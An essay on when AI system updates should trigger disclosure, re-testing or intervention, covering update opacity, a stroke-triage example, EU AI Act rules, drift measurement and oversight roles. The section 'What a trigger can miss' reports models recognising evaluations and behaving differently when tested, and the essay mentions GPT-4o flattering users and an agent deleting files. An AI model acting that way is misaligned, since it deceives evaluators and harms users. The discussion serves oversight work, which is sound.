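A trigger is a threshold, set in advance, that obliges someone to disclose, re-test or intervene when a system crosses it. Complaints can alert a developer to a change, but they don't oblige anyone to act. People decide how far to rely on an AI system partly from how it has behaved, so if it changes in a way that matters for those decisions, they can no longer judge from its record what to expect. Users seldom notice such changes, so someone who knows about a change should tell them.

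However, some people rely on a system for reasons other than its record. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, most people followed a language model before it had any track record. A change can't take away knowledge that people never had, so the argument works better for people who have learned how a system tends to behave, like the doctor in Bansal's example.

A change isn't always harmful. Mohanty's participants did better with the newer face-recognition model. A change matters when the system gets worse on cases a person has stopped checking, as the doctor's system did with elderly patients.

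The last step, telling users, may not help if the developer doesn't know what has changed, as Anthropic at first did not in August 2025. A notice that explains nothing may only make people trust the system more. So the first duty after a suspected change is often to test the system, and a notice is useful only once someone can say what has changed. Regulators and hospitals also need the test results, because they rely on safety evaluations of past behaviour, which a change can make out of date even if no user has formed any habits.

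### Better on average, different for the patient

Joshua Hatherley's *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) introduced the term "update opacity" for cases where even expert users can't explain why a new version of a system answers the same input differently. In *Update Opacity* (2026), Ferrario and Hatherley write that this can happen because nobody recorded the relevant information, because a clinician has no time to open the files that contain it, or because the clinician reads it and finds it too technical to use. They also apply the term to changes outside the model, such as a new alarm threshold or a redesigned screen, if these alter the answers or what the answers mean to users.

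Their main example is a system that helps hospitals sort stroke patients. It reads brain scans and patient details, then recommends treating the patient on the spot, transferring them to a specialist centre, or waiting and reassessing. After eight months, the hospitals upgrade their scanners, so the developer retrains the system on newer scans. Its overall accuracy improves slightly, but it recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and its advice on borderline cases flips more often. What doctors had learned about when to trust it is now partly out of date, and they have only minutes to decide.

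Announcing every update would bury doctors in notices, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose a rule for choosing which ones to announce. The provider first draws up a trustworthiness profile, a list of the things that matter for this use, with a way to measure each. They might include accuracy, security and how well human oversight works. The provider then divides the possible results into levels. Accuracy above 0.90 might count as the top level, for example, and a fall to a lower one would lead to reassessment or a return to the old version. While the system stays on the same level, the provider measures how far it has moved since deployment. The simplest method is to add up the changes in all the measures, ignoring whether they went up or down:

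Δ = |change in measure 1| + |change in measure 2| + …

If Δ is larger than a threshold ε, the provider tells users about the update.

Suppose the profile has only two measures, accuracy and the share of patients over 75 for whom the system recommends transfer, and ε is 0.10.

| | Accuracy | Transfer share, over 75 | Δ from deployment | Δ from the last version announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
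| Update 1 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Update 2 | 0.93 | 0.42 | **0.13** | **0.13** |
| Update 3 | 0.93 | 0.43 | **0.14** | 0.01 |
| Update 4 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0 | **0.13** |

The figures in bold would lead to a notice. The rule correctly flags update 2, which a provider looking only at accuracy would have missed. But comparing every version with the one at deployment leads to two mistakes. Update 3 would produce a second notice although almost nothing has changed since the first. Update 4 would produce none, although doctors who had got used to more transfers would suddenly see fewer. Comparing each version with the last one that users heard about avoids both mistakes.

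Ferrario and Hatherley prefer levels to a continuous scale because small fluctuations within a level don't lead to repeated reassessments. But fluctuations around the boundary between two levels still could. If the boundary were 0.9, a system whose score moved between 0.899 and 0.901 from week to week would change level each time, so the provider would need to ignore very small crossings.

For the stroke system, they suggest a short banner on the screen doctors already use, with the date and a warning that transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from before. Managers and auditors would get fuller records. They also describe a junior doctor who, four days after an update, wrongly keeps a patient under observation, and the patient gets worse. The provider can show that the system stayed within its limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff, but neither can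 show that the doctor knew about the change. A notice that the doctor had to acknowledge would fill that gap in the record, but it would prove only that the doctor had clicked on it. People who approve a coding agent's requests often click without reading closely.

### What EU law requires, and from when

The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions and medical devices, to complete a conformity assessment before selling them. The assessment checks the system against the Act's requirements, and the provider must repeat it after a substantial modification. According to Ferrario and Hatherley's summary of the rules, a change is substantial if it alters the system's intended purpose, or if it affects compliance and the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment. Changes that the provider defined and documented in advance,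 such as regular retraining within stated limits, don't count. The US Food and Drug Administration takes a similar approach to medical software, using a plan that states in advance which changes a manufacturer may make and how it will control them.

This rule lets providers improve a system without repeating the assessment each time. But if the stroke system's provider had planned for retraining, the update would need no new assessment, even though it left doctors' knowledge of the system out of date. The legal trigger depends on whether a system still complies, which it can do even if its behaviour has changed considerably.

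Providers must also collect and analyse information about how a system performs after release, and design it so that the people overseeing it can do their job. Under Article 14, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, overseers must be able to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance" and remain aware of automation bias. Overseers can recognise unexpected performance only if they know what to expect, and an unexplained update makes that knowledge less reliable.

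The AI Act names a psychological tendency, automation bias, which is unusual for a law. Awareness may do little to counter the bias, since Skitka's training about automation errors only partly worked. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the awareness duty is hard to enforce and that the Act's focus on providers doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a hospital that gives a doctor two minutes per scan can cause overreliance even if the provider designed the screen well.

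Most of these rules have little force yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the requirements for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 in areas such as recruitment, credit and education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The postponed parts include the oversight rule and the requirements that a conformity assessment checks. The European Commission's *AI Act Explorer* lists conformity assessment and monitoring after release under other parts of the Act, but there is little for a new assessment to check until the requirements apply.

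The new dates also give providers a reason to avoid significant changes. A high-risk system on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its provider significantly changes its design afterwards. A company that releases a stroke system in July 2028 could therefore stay outside these requirements for years by leaving the design unchanged, or by arguing that each change was minor. But an unchanged design can become unsafe as scanners and patients change.

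Companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind most chatbots, have had separate duties since August 2025, including keeping technical documentation. The Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Abraham and Bucknall complain that rules of this kind rely on terms such as "material change" without saying how much a system's behaviour must change to qualify. The Commission's guidelines set a numerical threshold for the computing power used to modify a model, but new instructions or a stricter filter can change a chatbot's behaviour while using hardly any computing power.

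### Matching the test results to the system in use

A published safety evaluation is useful to a regulator only if the system people use is still the one the company tested. Abraham and Bucknall examined whether outsiders could check this for nine companies. They scored each company on 29 questions, such as whether it offers fixed versions, documents changes and links its safety reports to particular versions. The average score was 16.4 out of 37 points, or 44.4%. Meta scored lowest, at 21.6%, and Cohere and OpenAI scored highest, at about 63% and 62%.

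Seven of the nine companies published numerical safety results, and six compared new versions with old ones. But none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in the report. For instance, developers can request a version of GPT-5 by date, but OpenAI's safety report describes "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking" without specifying which dated version produced the results. Anthropic came closest by stating in its report on Claude Opus 4.7 that it tested the final released version, but some of the report's figures on dangerous abilities are the highest from several internal versions.

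One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but didn't score the companies independently, so we don't know how closely two raters would have agreed. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the finding that no company offered a way to check. Where all nine companies scored zero, the researchers looked for counterexamples and found none.

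A model with the same name can behave differently depending on who runs it. Microsoft's Azure service, unlike OpenAI's own, adds a content filter to OpenAI's models by default. Availability can also differ. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, but Amazon's service listed it until September.

The hosting company Replicate offers a partial solution by identifying each version of a model with a fingerprint calculated from its contents and keeping old versions available. Testers can return months later and confirm that the version they tested has not changed. Companies that keep their models secret could publish fingerprints too, though outsiders would have to trust that each one matched the system in use.

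Outsiders could also run their own tests, but six of the nine companies have terms of service that forbid this or could discourage it. Cohere, which earned the highest percentage for transparency, bans benchmarking outright. Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose legal protection for people who test systems in good faith for research, auditing or governance.

### Three kinds of trigger

To replace "material change", Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, each with its own consequence.

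| Trigger | What sets it off | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in ability tests, a significant change in what the model refuses, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts move beyond a calibrated limit while the model's name stays the same | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the parts around the model, such as its instructions, filters, tools or computing allowance | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

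They offer numerical thresholds only as illustrations, and leave open which behaviours to measure and where to set the limits.

Past user complaints show how the triggers would complement one another. The Claude Code complaints in spring 2026 had three causes. Two of them, the reduced reasoning and the instruction to write less, would have set off the component trigger. A drift test could have caught the third, an accidental fault, but only if it included sessions left idle for an hour. When OpenAI's update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, a drift trigger would have helped only if someone had thought to measure flattery.

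Component triggers are the easiest to apply because they require no measurement. They would also go off constantly, mostly for changes that matter to nobody. That would be a serious problem if every change produced a notice to users, but a much smaller one if changes were recorded in a log that investigators could search. Such a log might have helped Anthropic's engineers find the traffic change behind the August 2025 jump in complaints sooner.

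### Measuring a shift in behaviour

The best-known early measurement of drift is by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large changes on several tasks. They also asked the same version the same questions again, and its answers differed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. This repeat test matters because a difference between two versions means little until we know how much one version's answers vary.

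*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) presents a method for detecting changes in a model's disposition, meaning its stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests. Kaplan wrote 30 questions about whether a model would seek more access or resources than its task needs and 30 about whether it would accept being stopped or modified, each in six wordings. A third set had 35 harmful requests. Another AI model labelled the replies. Kaplan first compared each of 40 model set-ups with itself on all three sets. Three of these 120 comparisons showed a difference, fewer than the six or so expected from a 5% false-alarm rate.

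The method also states the smallest change it can reliably detect:

smallest detectable drift = 2.8 × standard error

The standard error is the typical chance variation in the measured difference. Chance alone produces a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors only 5% of the time. The remaining 0.84 ensures that a real change of the stated size exceeds that threshold 80% of the time. With 30 questions, the smallest detectable drift was between about 3 and 11 percentage points, depending on the model and the behaviour. For harmful requests, it was between 11 and 23 points, so a model's compliance rate could rise by 10 points and the test could easily miss it.

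Detecting a drift half as large takes four times as many questions. Tracking rare behaviour requires especially large samples. To tell a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%, a tester needs about 4,000 independent replies from each version.

Kaplan then deliberately caused drift by training two small open models further on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. The table shows how far its rate of acceptable answers to the first set of questions fell below that of the same model trained only on correct advice.

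| Harmful share of the advice | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0 points | 1 | 1 | 9 | 12 |
| Reasoning off | 5 points | 15 | 30 | 36 | 43 |

The model trained on 75% harmful advice looked unchanged with reasoning on, but had drifted by 30 points with reasoning off. A company that tests a model with reasoning and then shortens the reasoning to save money could therefore release a model that behaves in ways its tests never showed. This is a good reason to count a reduced reasoning allowance as a component change that calls for a new test.

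Measurements of activations inside the model revealed the hidden drift, but they also changed when the training was harmless. Training on correct advice alone shifted the measurement for power-seeking, and harmful content added a further shift about half as large. A trigger based on that measurement alone would go off after almost any further training.

Kaplan tested only two small models and only deliberately harmful training, not provider updates. The results with reasoning on also came from different servers, and an unchanged model's scores could differ by up to 3 points between servers. Server differences are too small to explain the table's gaps between reasoning on and off, but a change of 2 or 3 points measured on two servers may not mean the model has changed.

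### Most alarms will be false

A threshold that works well for one comparison can work badly when used all year. Suppose a regulator runs 1,000 checks on AI systems, and the system has changed in 10 of them. If the test detects 90% of real changes and gives a false alarm in 5% of the other cases, it will raise 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so only about 15% of its alarms will be real. Investigators may then begin to ignore the alarms, as operators of over-sensitive warning systems can.

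| 1,000 checks | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 real changes, 5% false alarms | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 10 real changes, 0.5% false alarms | 9 | 5 | 65% |
| 10 real changes, 5% false alarms, each alarm tested again | 8 | 2 or 3 | 77% |
| 100 real changes, 5% false alarms | 90 | 45 | 67% |

Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% raises the share of alarms that are real to about 65%, but with the same questions, the stricter threshold would make the test miss more real changes. The test's sensitivity is z(0.90) − z(0.05), or about 2.9, so at a 0.5% false-alarm rate it would detect only about 64% of real changes. Keeping detection at 90% would take roughly three-quarters more questions in every check.

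Repeating the test with fresh questions whenever there is an alarm takes far fewer checks. It adds only 59 to the original 1,000 and removes nearly all the false alarms, but it misses one more real change. This works only if the false alarms are due to chance. If they come from a difference between servers, a second test on the same servers will probably produce the same false alarms.

The last row shows why a log of changes would help even if nobody read it daily. If a regulator tests systems soon after a logged change, real shifts in behaviour will be more common among the systems tested, so an alarm from the same imperfect test is much more likely to be correct. An alarm with no logged change warrants a second test before anyone acts on it.

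Testers need to look at each dimension of a model's behaviour separately. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found that a single score across seven dimensions did not show a fall of about 18 points in one of them. But running more tests makes false alarms more common. If each of seven independent tests has a 5% false-alarm rate, an unchanged model has a 30% chance of setting off at least one.

Developers and regulators should base their response on how likely an alarm is to be real and how much harm a delay could do. A 15% chance that an alarm is real is enough to justify another test, but not normally enough to justify withdrawing a product or notifying a million users. It might be enough to justify pausing a system that can delete databases.

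### What a trigger can miss

Once a company knows which tests can set off a trigger, it can train its models to do well on those and let other behaviour drift. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or giving qualified outsiders questions that companies haven't seen. New questions make it harder to tell whether a model has changed, however, because its scores on the old questions aren't comparable. Testers would need to put the new questions to both versions, which is possible only if the company keeps the old version available, as Replicate already does.

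A model may also behave differently in tests than in use. Kaplan describes a case in which outside evaluators declined to issue an alignment assessment of a model because it appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated. In a study Kaplan cites, a model given safety training on chat-style prompts behaved well in chat tests but still misbehaved when working as an agent. AI judges gave Kaplan's own questions a score of about 6 out of 7 for looking like a test. The questions that looked most like tests showed no less drift than the others, which is reassuring about accidental drift but not about a model that deliberately hides its behaviour. Questions drawn from real conversations would help, as would tests on long tasks with tools.

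A system can also cause harm without changing. A chatbot that has always given dangerous advice about medicines will pass every drift test, because its advice stays the same. The conditions around a system may also change, as when the hospitals upgraded their scanners. The stroke system would then receive unfamiliar images, and leaving it unchanged could be more dangerous than updating it. Drift tests can show that a safety evaluation may be out of date, but they can't replace the evaluation.

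A change in behaviour can trigger action only after it has begun. McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, argues that observing what a system does is not the same as controlling it, and that systems should check each action before it takes effect. OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o within days, but a user whose files an agent has deleted may not get them back. Limits on actions that nobody can undo therefore have to be in place before the system acts.

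### Who reads the alarm

A trigger needs someone to receive the signal and the authority to act on it. The framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* divides oversight into three layers. Here they are applied to the stroke system:

| Layer | Who | What they see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The doctor on duty | One recommendation, and any notice about an update | Override it for this patient |
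| Systemic | The developer's engineers, the hospital's safety officer | Results across many patients, and drift alarms | Retrain the system, restore the old version or limit its use to some patients |
| Compliance | A compliance officer or regulator | Change logs, test reports and patients' complaints | Require retraining and enforce the rules |

Unconfirmed drift alarms should probably go to the engineers who maintain the system. A doctor on a night shift can't investigate an alarm that is probably false, and can't fix the model if it is real. Once the engineers have confirmed a change and know which patients it affects, they should tell the doctor. Night staff should also report changes in the system's behaviour to the engineers. They may be the first to notice that it has begun to recommend more transfers, but only the engineers can find out why.

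Overseers need the skill, authority and willingness to intervene, and a practical way to do so at the time. A safety officer who sees an alarm but needs the supplier's permission to switch the system off is responsible for the system but cannot control it. According to the framework, arrangements like this create an illusion of control and can make the overseer a scapegoat when something goes wrong. Having several overseers can also cause problems. Applying the framework to a hiring system with two official overseers revealed a risk that responsibility would be spread so thinly that neither would act.

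Regulators have the authority to act but often lack the information, because outsiders can't tell which version of a model is running or what else in the system has changed. The Digital Omnibus gives the EU's AI Office more power to get this information, at least for the systems it supervises, which include some built on general-purpose models. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the office can open investigations, demand information, carry out inspections and, for continuing infringements, impose penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover. If a company has kept a record of changes, the office could ask for it and compare the dates with users' complaints.
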